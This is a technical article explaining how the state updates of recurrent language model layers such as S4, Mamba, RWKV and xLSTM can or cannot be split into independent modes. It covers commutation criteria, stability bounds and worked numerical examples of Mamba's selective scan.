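# Input-dependent transitions in Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, and the limits of fixed decompositions

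## Linear recurrence, modes and blocks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models use attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one and so needs a record that grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory, called the state, and updates it once per token. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are three families of language model built on recurrent layers. Simpler recurrent models apply the same linear rule at every token, and linear algebra can usually split such a rule into parts that never interact. In these three families, the current token can change the rule, and whether the parts stay separate depends on the architecture.

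Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, describes one step of a linear recurrent layer by two equations, one for the state and one for the output. The state changes by the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t.

Here u_t is the layer's input at token t, and h_t is the state after that token. The transition matrix A_t multiplies the old state before the input is added, and the write map B_t sets where the input enters the state. The output is y_t = C_t h_t, where C_t is the read map. Rochau also allows a direct term from input to output that bypasses the state, which the formulas below omit. A layer of this form is called a state-space model (SSM). Its update is linear in the old state, plus an added write. For now the matrices are the same at every token, so A, B and C need no subscripts.

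The best-known model with a constant transition is S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) for sequences of ten thousand steps or more. An S4 layer receives H signals, called channels. It runs an independent copy of the recurrence on each channel, with its own state of N numbers, then mixes the H results. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) describes the same layer as one large system whose state has HN numbers and whose matrices are zero outside H blocks on the diagonal. The layer it introduces, S5, has a single state that all channels write to and read from. Many later models use an intermediate design that groups channels into heads. The channels in a head share a transition, but each keeps its own part of the state.

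### From one matrix to separate modes

Start from an empty state and apply the rule repeatedly. The first input passes through A once at the second step, twice at the third, and so on, which gives

y_t = C B u_t + C A B u_{t−1} + C A² B u_{t−2} + …

With one input and one output, C A^k B is a single number, the weight that the layer gives to an input from k steps earlier. These weights determine how past inputs affect the output, and they depend on k only through A^k.

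Powers of a matrix are awkward unless the matrix is diagonal. Suppose A has N independent eigenvectors, directions that A rescales without turning them into anything else. With those directions as the columns of a matrix P, A = P Λ P⁻¹, where Λ holds the scaling factors (the eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_N) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now describe the state in the new coordinates z_t = P⁻¹ h_t. The recurrence becomes

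z_t = Λ z_{t−1} + P⁻¹B u_t,  y_t = C P z_t.

Gu and colleagues prove that such a change of basis leaves the map from inputs to outputs unchanged. In the new basis, each coordinate of z evolves independently of the others. If b_i and c_i are the entries of P⁻¹B and CP, the weight on an input k steps old is the sum of c_i b_i λ_i^k over all i, and each term in that sum is called a mode.

A small example shows the difference. Let A have rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), let B write into the first coordinate only, and let C read the second coordinate only. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. In eigenvector coordinates, an input of 1 adds 0.5 to each mode, and the output is the first mode minus the second. The inputs are 1, 0 and 2.

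| Step | Input | State h | Modal state z | Output of slow mode (0.9) | Output of fast mode (0.5) | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | (2.53, 0.28) | (1.405, 1.125) | 1.405 | −1.125 | 0.28 |

In the original coordinates, the third step takes four multiplications because each coordinate feeds the other: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 2 = 2.53 for the first and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the second. In modal coordinates it takes two: 0.9 × 0.45 + 1 = 1.405 and 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.125. The outputs agree. The effect of one coordinate on the other is the difference of two exponentials, 0.5 × 0.9^k − 0.5 × 0.5^k, which starts at zero, peaks three steps after the input and then fades.

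### Oscillations, repeated eigenvalues and blocks

Some real matrices don't have enough real eigenvectors to be diagonalized in real coordinates. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −0.9) and (0.9, 0) rotates the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth at each step, so (1, 0) goes to (0, 0.9), then (−0.81, 0), then (0, −0.729). No nonzero real vector stays on its own line, so the matrix has no real eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues are the complex pair ±0.9i, and it is diagonal in complex coordinates. The magnitude of a complex eigenvalue sets the decay per step, and its phase sets the rotation per step. A mode fades whenever the magnitude is below 1.

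To use only real numbers, one can keep each complex pair together as a 2-by-2 block. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) show how in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*. They take the real and imaginary parts of one eigenvector as the two new axes, and A then acts on those axes as a rotation with shrinkage. Multiplying by this block is the same arithmetic as multiplying by the complex number, so the choice affects only the notation.

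Repeated eigenvalues can make a matrix impossible to diagonalize. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has only one eigenvector, so no basis, real or complex, makes it diagonal. Such matrices are rare in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to the entries removes the problem, as Orvieto and colleagues note, but the resulting basis can be numerically useless. Replacing the 0 with one millionth separates the eigenvalues to 0.901 and 0.899, but the two eigenvectors are nearly parallel, and P⁻¹ then contains entries of about 500. The problem is severe in S4, whose transition starts from a matrix called HiPPO, chosen for storing long histories. HiPPO has a diagonal form, but Gu and colleagues show that the required change of basis has entries as large as 2^(4N/3), about 10^25 for a state of 64 numbers. They worked around this by splitting the matrix into a part with a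 well-behaved basis and a low-rank correction. S5 drops the correction at initialization and loses little.

When A can't be made diagonal, it may still be block-diagonal. If A is zero outside K square blocks along its diagonal, the state splits into K groups, no group's update depends on another group, and the output is a sum of K contributions, one from each group. The entries within each block are unrestricted, so the coordinates in a group can interact in any linear way.

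In *ParaRNN*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) build a network on this plan, placing many small recurrent units side by side and combining their states with a final matrix. They call the elementary behaviours of a recurrent matrix its recurrence features. A real eigenvalue gives a type R feature, which without a nonlinearity is exponential decay, and a complex pair gives a type C feature, a damped wave. The number after the letter counts how often the eigenvalue repeats within its block, so R-1 and C-1 are ordinary modes and higher numbers mark the troublesome case of a repeated eigenvalue.

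Their first theorem settles how small the blocks can be. When d is even, any real d-by-d matrix of rank at least two is arbitrarily close to a matrix that some real change of basis turns into 2-by-2 blocks. 1-by-1 blocks are not enough, because eigenvalues move continuously as the entries change, so no tiny adjustment turns the quarter-circle rotation above into two real decays. 2-by-2 blocks are enough because a typical matrix has distinct eigenvalues. The complex ones come in pairs, and the real ones are even in number, so they can also share blocks two at a time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new basis is well-behaved, so the S4 difficulty can come back.

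Experiments by Cai and colleagues give some evidence of how much the theorem matters for trained networks. They generated data from a 128-unit recurrent network and fitted ParaRNN layers with block sizes doubling from 1 to 128. The error dropped sharply between sizes 1 and 2 and hardly changed after that. They also counted features in trained networks of standard types. In time-series forecasting they found only R-1 and C-1, and on scrambled digit images even networks that started from R-4 and C-2 blocks moved to R-1 and C-1. These counts are weaker evidence about learning than they seem, because almost any disturbance of the weights would break up the higher blocks. This follows from Cai and colleagues' proof that a matrix with continuously distributed random entries has, with probability one, no features beyond R-1, R-2 and C-1.

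### Why the nonlinearity matters

The older recurrent networks in those experiments differ from S4 in one respect that matters a great deal here. They pass each coordinate of the new state through a nonlinear function σ, so that h_t = σ(A h_{t−1} + B u_t). In modal coordinates this reads

z_t = P⁻¹ σ( P (Λ z_{t−1} + P⁻¹B u_t) ).

If σ does nothing, P⁻¹ and P cancel and the modes separate. They generally do not cancel if σ acts on each original coordinate, because an original coordinate can combine several modes. With the P of the earlier example, suppose the state just before σ is (1, −1), which lies wholly in the fast mode and has modal coordinates (0, 1). Let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (1, 0), or (0.5, 0.5) in modal coordinates, so ReLU has halved the fast component and introduced a slow one.

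Cai and colleagues move P outside σ to motivate their design, but they note that this is an approximation and that the two sides generally differ. ParaRNN is therefore a network trained in blocks from the start, not a decomposition of an existing dense network. On the scrambled digits, it reached 93.93% accuracy against 90.31% for the ordinary network, though the final combining step may account for part of the gain. The block version of the LSTM, an older gated network, scored 94.10% against 94.20% for the ordinary LSTM. Even inside a single block, the eigenvalue λ doesn't fully determine how one state affects the next. That effect is λ times the slope of σ at that step, and the slope depends on the data. When a ReLU outputs zero, for example, its slope is zero and the memory is erased whatever the value of λ.

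Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, look for groups of hidden variables in brain recordings that evolve independently. They allow several dimensions per group because a property such as visual texture is unlikely to fit in one. Their block-diagonal method has the same limit, since it is valid in theory only when σ is the identity. For the nonlinear case, they penalize statistical dependence between groups during training. On synthetic data from two independent three-dimensional systems, the measured dependence was about 0.13 with the penalty and 0.86 without it, compared with a true value of 0.1. Both networks reconstructed the observations about equally well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) near 0.85, so a good fit evidently doesn't show that the groups are separate.

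Making the recurrence linear simplifies the algebra and can also improve accuracy. Orvieto and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the recurrence but kept nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones. On images read pixel by pixel, accuracy rose from 69.9% with the usual tanh function to 72.2%, and on ListOps, a task of nested list operations, it rose from 43.9% to 50.4%. Training the recurrence directly in complex diagonal form, instead of with a dense matrix, raised image accuracy to 86.5%. Their final layer, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), consists of modes by construction, each with a trained magnitude below 1 and a trained phase. The decomposition is therefore exact within one layer, but not across layers, because the nonlinear layers in between mix the modes' outputs.

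### What the decomposition is good for

Modes make a trained layer easier to understand because its output y_t is a sum of one contribution from each mode, with no interaction terms. Each mode also has a time constant, −1/ln|λ|, the number of steps over which its contents shrink to about 37% of their original size. In the example, the slow mode has a time constant of 9.5 steps and the fast mode 1.4, so the fast mode cannot carry information across a paragraph.

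Modes can also be removed without affecting one another. Deleting the fast mode in the example does not change the slow mode's values, which are still 0.5, 0.45 and 1.405. Holding the second original coordinate at zero instead changes the first from 2.53 to 2.49 at the third step, because the first no longer receives feedback from the second. Removing a mode is therefore a much better way to test what one part does.

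Modes still need careful interpretation. At step 1 the two modes contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to an output of zero, so a mode can be large and matter only because it cancels another. Slow modes also accumulate input. Orvieto and colleagues calculate that under random input of unit variance the average squared state is 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is 5.3 for the slow mode here and 1.3 for the fast one, before accounting for any difference in how strongly the input writes to them. The LRU rescales its inputs to compensate. The length of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so b_i and c_i mean little separately; the output depends on their product. If two eigenvalues are equal, even the directions of their eigenvectors are arbitrary within the plane they share.

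The analysis so far assumes a constant A, but the recurrent layers now in wide use do not have one. Most of these layers are in hybrids, models that alternate recurrent layers with attention. Raschka's catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (October 2026) with 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers, Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026) with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) with 69 layers of a related type, Kimi Delta Attention, and 24 attention layers. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 23 of 138 catalogued models with DeltaNet, Kimi Delta or similar linear-attention layers and 9 with Mamba or xLSTM's mLSTM layers. In the Nemotron model, five sixths of the layers that move information between tokens are recurrent, and a study of its attention layers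 alone would miss them. In Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta layers, the current token sets the transition, so a product of k different matrices replaces the power A^k, and a basis that diagonalizes one of them may not diagonalize the next.

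## When one decomposition holds for every input

Let the current token change the transition, the write and the read, so that h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t and y_t = C_t h_t. An input written at step s then passes through A_{s+1}, A_{s+2} and so on up to A_t before the layer reads it at step t. The product of these transitions is

Φ(t, s) = A_t A_{t−1} … A_{s+1},

with Φ(t, t) equal to the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. Starting from an empty state, the output y_t is the sum of C_t Φ(t, s) B_s u_s over all steps s up to t, where Φ(t, s) is this product. It replaces the power A^{t−s} of the constant case, so the tokens between write and read now matter, and sometimes so does their order.

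Suppose one kind of token has the transition F with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), the matrix from the earlier example, and another has F′ with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). F scales them by 0.9 and 0.5, and F′ scales them by 0.8 and 0.2. Applying both matrices, in either order, scales them by 0.72 and 0.1. The modes are therefore the same for both kinds of token, and only their rates vary.

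The third kind of token has the transition G with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5). G has the same eigenvalues as F, but its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. From the state (1, 0), F followed by G gives (0.63, 0.10), while G followed by F gives (0.63, 0.18). In the modal coordinates of F, G has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), so every G token adds a fifth of each mode to the other.

### The commutation criterion

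A layer has a fixed basis if a single invertible matrix P makes P⁻¹AP diagonal for every transition A that the layer can produce, over all inputs and steps. Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models on Regular Languages* that this condition is much stricter than the one for a constant transition, which almost any matrix satisfies. Rochau uses a classical theorem of linear algebra to state that the condition holds exactly when each transition is diagonalizable and every two transitions commute, meaning that AA′ = A′A.

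One direction of the proof is short. If P diagonalizes both A and A′, then A = PΛP⁻¹ and A′ = PΛ′P⁻¹, so AA′ = PΛΛ′P⁻¹. Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so ΛΛ′ = Λ′Λ, and therefore AA′ = A′A.

For the other direction, suppose that A and A′ commute and that Av = λv. Then A(A′v) = A′(Av) = λ(A′v), so A′ maps each eigenspace of A (all the vectors that A scales by the same λ) into itself. Because A is diagonalizable, its eigenspaces together span the state space. A′ remains diagonalizable on each of them, so each has a basis of eigenvectors of A′, which are also eigenvectors of A. A third matrix that commutes with both maps each shared eigenspace of A and A′ into itself, so we can split these spaces again in the same way. A layer may have infinitely many transitions, but an N-by-N matrix has only N² entries, so at most N² transitions are enough to write all the others as linear combinations.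 A basis that diagonalizes those few also diagonalizes every combination of them.

With such a basis, each mode i has a rate λ_i(t) at token t, and the weight on an input from step s is the sum over i of

c_i(t) λ_i(t) λ_i(t−1) … λ_i(s+1) b_i(s).

This is the formula for a constant transition, with the power replaced by a running product. The criterion does not involve the write and read maps, so they may depend on the input in any way. If every position uses the same rule and the transition depends only on the current token, comparing pairs of tokens is enough to check the criterion for texts of any length. If the rule also uses the position or earlier tokens, the criterion can hold on short texts and fail on longer ones.

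We can observe one consequence of the criterion without inspecting the state. If each write, read and transition depends only on its own token and the transitions commute, swapping two tokens between a write and a later read doesn't change the weight connecting the write to the read. Rochau uses this as a test, since a change in the weight proves that some transitions don't commute. A commuting layer can still be sensitive to word order, because moving a token changes which later tokens act on what it wrote.

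Two modes can be distinguished only if some token gives them different rates, just as the modes of a constant transition can be distinguished only if their eigenvalues differ. Input dependence can help, since two modes with the same rate at one token may have different rates at another. If every transition is a multiple of the identity, A_t = a_t I, every basis diagonalizes all of them, so the transitions single out no modes.

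### Defective matrices and non-commuting pairs

A fixed basis can fail to exist because a single matrix is defective, meaning it has too few eigenvectors to form one. The shift register in H3, an earlier language model, is an example. It moves every stored number one place along at each step and drops the last. An arbitrarily small change to the matrix can remove the defect. Rochau proves that, if the read is continuous, complex diagonal layers can approximate the outputs of any layer with a constant transition as closely as desired on a given finite text.

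The other failure involves a pair of matrices, F and G, that do not commute. Their commutator, FG − GF, has rows (0, −0.08) and (0.08, 0). It varies continuously with the entries of F and G, so a small enough change to them cannot make it zero. But a small change can easily stop two commuting matrices from commuting, because matrices with random entries almost never commute. If a trained layer has an exact fixed basis, its designers probably built it in.

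How much a failure matters depends on the size of the commutator. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) work in continuous time, where each token supplies a generator X, and a token lasting one unit of time has the matrix exponential e^X as its transition. Their "commutator mass" combines the commutators of the generators at all pairs of times in a short window. For two successive tokens with generators X and Y, it is half the size of YX − XY. They prove that when a single layer whose generators commute approximates a layer whose generators don't, some short input causes an error that scales with this quantity. These errors can accumulate over a long text, so even weak mixing may eventually matter.

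Transitions commute if their generators do, but the converse is false. Rochau's example is two full turns about different axes in three dimensions. The generators don't commute, but the transitions do because each full turn is the identity.

The choice between real and complex coordinates affects only the condition on single matrices, so complex numbers don't help with a pair that doesn't commute. Rotations of one plane always commute, since a turn of 30 degrees and a turn of 90 degrees make 120 degrees in either order. The complex vectors (1, i) and (1, −i) are eigenvectors of all these rotations, so a layer whose rotation angle depends on the token has a fixed complex basis. It has no fixed real basis unless every angle is a multiple of 180 degrees. Rochau shows that, in general, a set of real transitions has a fixed complex basis exactly when one real basis splits them all into single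 numbers and 2-by-2 blocks, each block a rotation times a scaling. The real blocks used for constant transitions therefore still work when the angle and decay vary by token.

### Subspaces that every transition preserves

A layer without a full set of shared modes may still have a coarser split. A transition preserves a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, if it maps every vector in the subspace to a vector in the same subspace. A fixed split into blocks requires complementary subspaces that every transition preserves. Subspaces are complementary if every state can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each. In a basis that combines the bases of these subspaces, every transition is block-diagonal. Conversely, if every transition is block-diagonal in some fixed basis, the basis vectors for each block span a preserved subspace. Transitions needn't commute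 within a block. Modes are the special case in which every subspace is a line.

A decomposition needs more than one preserved subspace. The earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) preserves the first axis but no other line. Its second coordinate affects the first but not the reverse, so only the first can be deleted without changing the other. Commuting transitions always have at least this one-way structure in complex coordinates, because another classical theorem guarantees a single basis in which all of them are zero below the diagonal.

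F preserves only the lines through (1, 1) and (1, −1), and G preserves only the two axes, so no single split of the plane works for both. Two larger matrices with random entries also almost never share a preserved subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. Cai and colleagues' result that 2-by-2 blocks suffice for nearly any single matrix therefore does not extend to sets of matrices.

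One can search for a split using projections. Let E be the projection that keeps a state's part in one subspace and drops its parts in the others. Every transition matrix A preserves both the kept and the dropped subspace exactly when EA = AE for every A. These equations are linear in the entries of E, so solving them gives all the matrices that commute with every transition. The state splits if these matrices include a projection other than zero and the identity.

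In practice, the architecture usually determines the blocks. Each head is a block because the layer's transition has only zeros between heads. Rochau notes that the commutation criterion then applies block by block, so the layer has a fixed basis exactly when each head has one. A head that fails the criterion can still be studied separately from the layer's other heads.

### Why single-step eigenvalues can mislead

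With a shared basis, eigenvalues describe long products as well as single steps, because the rates of each mode multiply. Rochau gives the resulting bound, which is that the product Φ(t, s) can lengthen a state by at most a factor of the condition number of P times the largest magnitude among the modes' running products. The condition number is 1 when the modes are perpendicular and grows as they become nearly parallel. For the earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0.000001, 0.9), it is about 1,000. The bound can be very loose, since growth for this matrix peaks at a factor of about 4 before the state decays. Still, the example shows that a state can grow temporarily even when every eigenvalue is below 1.

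When transition matrices don't commute, the state can grow even if each matrix's eigenvalues suggest that it will vanish. Let U have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let L have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have only zero as an eigenvalue, and either one applied twice erases the state, so an analyst who looked at the eigenvalues token by token would conclude that the layer forgets almost immediately. But UL has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so one of its eigenvalues is 4. Starting from (1, 0), L gives (0, 2), U then gives (4, 0), and after ten alternating steps the state is (1024, 0).

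The problem remains even when U and L aren't defective. If the top left entry of each is 0.1 instead of 0, both matrices have the distinct eigenvalues 0.1 and 0 and are therefore diagonalizable, but their product has the eigenvalue 4.01.

The joint spectral radius is the exact worst-case growth rate per transition: the limit, as k increases, of the k-th root of the largest growth that any sequence of k transitions can cause. *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems* (2025), which concerns systems that switch among several matrices, defines stability as a joint spectral radius below 1. For U and L the value is 2, although each has a largest eigenvalue of 0. The measure covers every possible order of transitions, including orders that no real text would produce, so a value above 1 doesn't show that a language model becomes unstable in use.

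A shared energy is often easier to work with. Let the energy be V(h) = hᵀQh, where Q is a symmetric matrix chosen so that V is positive for every nonzero state. With Q = I, V is the squared length of the state. Suppose that for some ρ below 1, V(Ah) ≤ ρ²V(h) for every transition A and every state h. Then, without writes, k tokens reduce V to at most ρ^{2k} times its starting value, whatever their order. If the state starts empty and each write has an energy of at most b², the energy never exceeds b²/(1 − ρ)².

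F and G pass this test with Q = I and ρ = 0.9, because both are symmetric and their eigenvalues have magnitude at most 0.9. Although they have no common modes, the contribution of earlier states decays at a guaranteed rate under every sequence of them. When a fixed basis does exist and all rates have magnitude at most ρ, squared length in modal coordinates serves as the energy. The energy test therefore covers all the cases that eigenvalues alone can settle, plus others such as F and G.

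A system with a joint spectral radius below 1 is stable, but it may not have a single quadratic energy shared by all its transitions. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), a study of a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead constructs a shared energy from several quadratic pieces.

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, prove a continuous-time version for selective layers, where the input sets the transition, write or read. They treat the signal that selects the matrices separately from the signal that drives the state. If one quadratic energy decays at a uniform rate for every possible selection, and the write map is bounded, then the starting state fades exponentially and a bounded drive keeps the state bounded. They describe the related assumption that one energy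 covers every selection as strong, and don't claim that every Mamba model satisfies it.

They also derive a test for each token in Mamba that compares the energy the state gains with the product of the layer's input and output, after subtracting a small required loss. They trained SST, a forecasting network with a Mamba branch and an attention branch, with a penalty for violations in the Mamba branch. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecast length, the average violation fell from 0.0358 to 0.0029, while the average squared forecasting error barely changed, from 0.385804 to 0.385815. The largest violation fell only from 2.60 to 1.90, so the penalty did not guarantee that every token passes the test. It also did not make forecasts more accurate on corrupted inputs. The remaining violations probably have little to do with mixing, because Mamba's transitions are diagonal with decays below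 1 and so never increase the squared length of the state. A violation must come from the writes and reads, or from a decay so close to 1 that the state loses less energy than required.

*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) runs into the same difficulty when shrinking a model's state. The usual method relies on two quadratic forms, called Gramians, which measure how strongly inputs reach each direction of the state and how strongly the output depends on it. In a selective layer, one pair of Gramians would have to satisfy an inequality for every possible input. Finding such a pair takes a lot of computation, and one may not exist. Averaging the matrices over inputs takes less computation, but the average system may be unstable when the method needs a stable one. The average can also fail to show that the state grows. For example, alternating between U and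 L doubles the state at every step, but their average has eigenvalues 1 and −1, which suggest that the state's size stays constant.

### A basis that moves with the input

An obvious objection is that the basis could change along with the transition. Let P_t be the basis in use after token t, and let z_t = P_t⁻¹h_t. The recurrence becomes

z_t = P_t⁻¹A_tP_{t−1} z_{t−1} + P_t⁻¹B_t u_t.

The simplest choice for P_t is the matrix of eigenvectors of A_t. The new transition is then Λ_t P_t⁻¹P_{t−1}, where P_t⁻¹P_{t−1} converts the old modal coordinates into the new ones. This conversion mixes modes whenever the eigenvectors change direction. For a G token after an F token, the new transition has rows (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.5), so both new modes depend on both old ones. Diagonalizing each token's matrix separately therefore does not decompose the recurrence.

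Rochau shows that another choice removes the mixing completely. Assume that every transition is invertible, and let P_t = Φ(t, 0), the product of all the transitions so far. Then P_t⁻¹A_tP_{t−1} = I, and the recurrence becomes

z_t = z_{t−1} + Φ(t, 0)⁻¹B_t u_t,  y_t = C_t Φ(t, 0) z_t.

The state is now a running sum with no decay or mixing, but the complexity has only moved from the transition into the write and read maps. Both maps contain Φ(t, 0), so each depends on every token up to the current one.

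Rochau proves that for any sequence of nonzero rates, some moving basis gives the layer a diagonal transition with exactly those rates. A decay rate measured in a moving basis may therefore reflect only the analyst's choice of basis. In a fixed basis, the rates are eigenvalues of the actual transitions, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

The running-sum form can also overflow. If the state is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at every token, this form must multiply the input at step t by 0.9^{−t}, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 840 tokens. Software can avoid this by restarting the rescaling in short chunks of text.

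For some commuting transitions, shifting the transitions into the writes and reads is useful and takes little compute. If every token rotates the state in the same fixed planes, one running sum of angles per plane is enough to shift all the rotation, as the Mamba-3 code does. When transitions don't commute, the shift generally requires carrying a full matrix product, which has N² entries for a state of N numbers.

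A moving basis can help describe what happened on one text, but a coordinate of z_t isn't a stable component of the model, because deleting it removes a different direction of the original state at each token and on each text. The objection does limit what non-commutation proves. If writes and reads may depend on the entire prefix, a diagonal recurrence can reproduce the outputs of any layer with invertible transitions. The commutation criterion becomes informative when writes and reads may use only a few recent tokens, a restriction that a fixed change of basis always satisfies.

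### Four classes of recurrent layer

These distinctions give four classes, according to how much of the decomposition is the same for every input.

| Class | State update | What stays fixed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant transition | A h_{t−1} plus a write | Modes and their rates, if A is diagonalizable | S4, S5, LRU |
| Fixed basis, changing rates | P Λ_t P⁻¹ h_{t−1} plus a write | Modes, but not their rates | Mamba, mLSTM |
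| Changing basis | A_t h_{t−1} plus a write, with transitions that don't all commute | Only the subspaces that every transition preserves, such as heads | RWKV-7, DeltaNet |
| Not linear in the state | A nonlinear function of h_{t−1} and the input | No transition matrix that the input alone determines | LSTM, sLSTM |

The third class describes a layer with typical weights. Special weights can make all its transitions commute, for instance by confining every change to a single direction, so a particular trained layer may be simpler than its general formula. It is more plausible that the transitions nearly commute than that they commute exactly, and the size of their commutators on real text would measure how close they come.

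In the first three classes, once the input has fixed the transition, contributions to the old state add up: A_t(h + h′) = A_t h + A_t h′. This fails in the fourth class because the gates depend partly on the old state they act on. Suppose a layer multiplies a one-number state h by the gate 1/(1 + e^{−h}). A state of 1 becomes 0.73, but a state of 2 becomes 1.76 instead of twice 0.73, or 1.46. If two earlier tokens contributed 1 each, the update doesn't determine how much of the 1.76 belongs to either. A split into groups of units can still hold in this class if no group's update depends on another group's state, because such a split doesn't require linearity.

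## Mamba: fixed modes, input-dependent decay and writes

An S4 layer applies the same decay, write and read to every token, so it can't skip filler or hold on to a particular word. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) tested this limitation with selective copying, where a model must reproduce a few tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. An S4 layer without surrounding gates scored 18.3%. Making the step size, write and read depend on the input raised the score to 97.0%. Inside a full Mamba block, the same change raised it from 56.4% to 99.8%. Gu and Dao changed all three at once, so these scores don't show which matters most.

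### One token through the selective scan

A Mamba-1 block widens its input, usually to twice as many channels. It then passes each channel through a short convolution (a weighted sum over the last few tokens) and a smooth nonlinearity, which gives one number u_t per channel at each token. Each channel has its own state of N numbers, where N is 16 in the released models.

For each token, the layer computes three things from the u_t of all channels together. One is the step size Δ_t, a positive number for each channel. The others are B_t and C_t, vectors of N numbers that every channel uses. Coordinate i of one channel's state then changes by

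h_i(t) = exp(Δ_t A_i) h_i(t−1) + Δ_t B_i(t) u_t,

and the channel's output is the sum of C_i(t) h_i(t) over i. The block adds a direct term from u_t and multiplies the result by a gate that it computes from a separate branch.

Each channel has its own rates A_1 to A_N, which are trained constants. The transition matrix is diagonal, with the decays exp(Δ_t A_i) as its entries, and the full write map is Δ_t B_t. Mamba computes each rate as minus an exponential, so the rates are always negative and every decay lies between 0 and 1.

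An example channel has two coordinates, with rates A = (−1, −0.1) and old state (1, 1). The first token has Δ = 0.1 and B = (1, 1). The second has Δ = 2, B = (0.5, 0) and C = (0.5, 1). The input u is 1 for both tokens.

| Quantity | Fast mode (A = −1) | Slow mode (A = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Decay at token 1 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Write at token 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| State after token 1 | 1.005 | 1.090 |
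| Decay at token 2 | 0.135 | 0.819 |
| Write at token 2 | 1 | 0 |
| State after token 2 | 1.136 | 0.892 |
| Contribution to the output at token 2 | 0.568 | 0.892 |

The output at token 2 is 1.460. No number in either column depends on the state in the other column.

Computing the states one token after another would leave most of a GPU idle during training. Mamba instead uses a parallel scan, which represents each token as a pair (decay, write). Two successive pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) combine into (a′a, a′b + b′). For the fast mode, (0.905, 0.1) and (0.135, 1) combine into (0.122, 1.014), and applying that pair to the old state of 1 gives 1.136 again. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so the GPU can combine neighbouring tokens in parallel, then combine neighbouring results, and so on. The same method works for any transition matrices, but Rochau notes that combining two dense N-by-N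 transitions takes on the order of N³ operations, against N for diagonal ones. This is a practical reason to build a layer with a fixed basis.

The write in the formula above is simpler than the one Gu and Dao published. Their paper assumes that the input stays constant for a duration Δ_t, which gives a write coefficient of (exp(Δ_t A_i) − 1)/A_i instead of Δ_t. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released code uses Δ_t. The two coefficients are close when Δ_t = 0.1. When Δ_t = 2, the published coefficient is 0.865 for the fast mode and 1.813 for the slow one, while the code uses 2 for both. Anyone who calculates mode contributions from the paper's formula will therefore get the wrong numbers for tokens with large steps.

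The difference also affects the comparison with gated networks. Gu and Dao prove that with one coordinate, A = −1 and B = 1, the layer becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t u_t, where the gate g_t is a sigmoid function of the input. The proof uses the published write. The code also keeps a fraction 1 − g_t of the old state, but it multiplies the new input by −ln(1 − g_t), which can exceed 1.

### A fixed bank of modes on an input-dependent clock

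Because the transitions are diagonal in the same coordinates for every token, they meet the commutation criterion, and the coordinates of each channel are its modes. Their combined effect is also simple. The decay of mode i from step s to step t is

exp(Δ_{s+1} A_i) × … × exp(Δ_t A_i) = exp(A_i (Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_t)).

In the example, the two step sizes add up to 2.1. The fraction of the old state that remains is exp(−2.1) = 0.122 in the fast mode and exp(−0.21) = 0.811 in the slow mode.

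This identity gives the step size a natural meaning. Let τ_t be the sum of all step sizes up to token t. Rochau treats τ_t as the time at which token t ends in a continuous system, so each token lasts for a duration that depends on the input. A Mamba-1 channel is then a set of modes with fixed rates, running on a clock that the input speeds up or slows down. The weight on an input from step s is the sum over i of

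C_i(t) exp(A_i (τ_t − τ_s)) Δ_s B_i(s).

The decay depends only on the elapsed clock time, so twenty tokens with a step size of 0.1 decay old contents as much as one token with a step size of 2.

Each channel has its own step size, but the step sizes are related. In the simplest version, the layer computes one number per token, adds a trained offset for each channel and makes the result positive. Gu and Dao chose this because a token that the layer should ignore ought to have a small step size in every channel. The general version replaces the single number with a short vector, which lets the step sizes differ more between channels.

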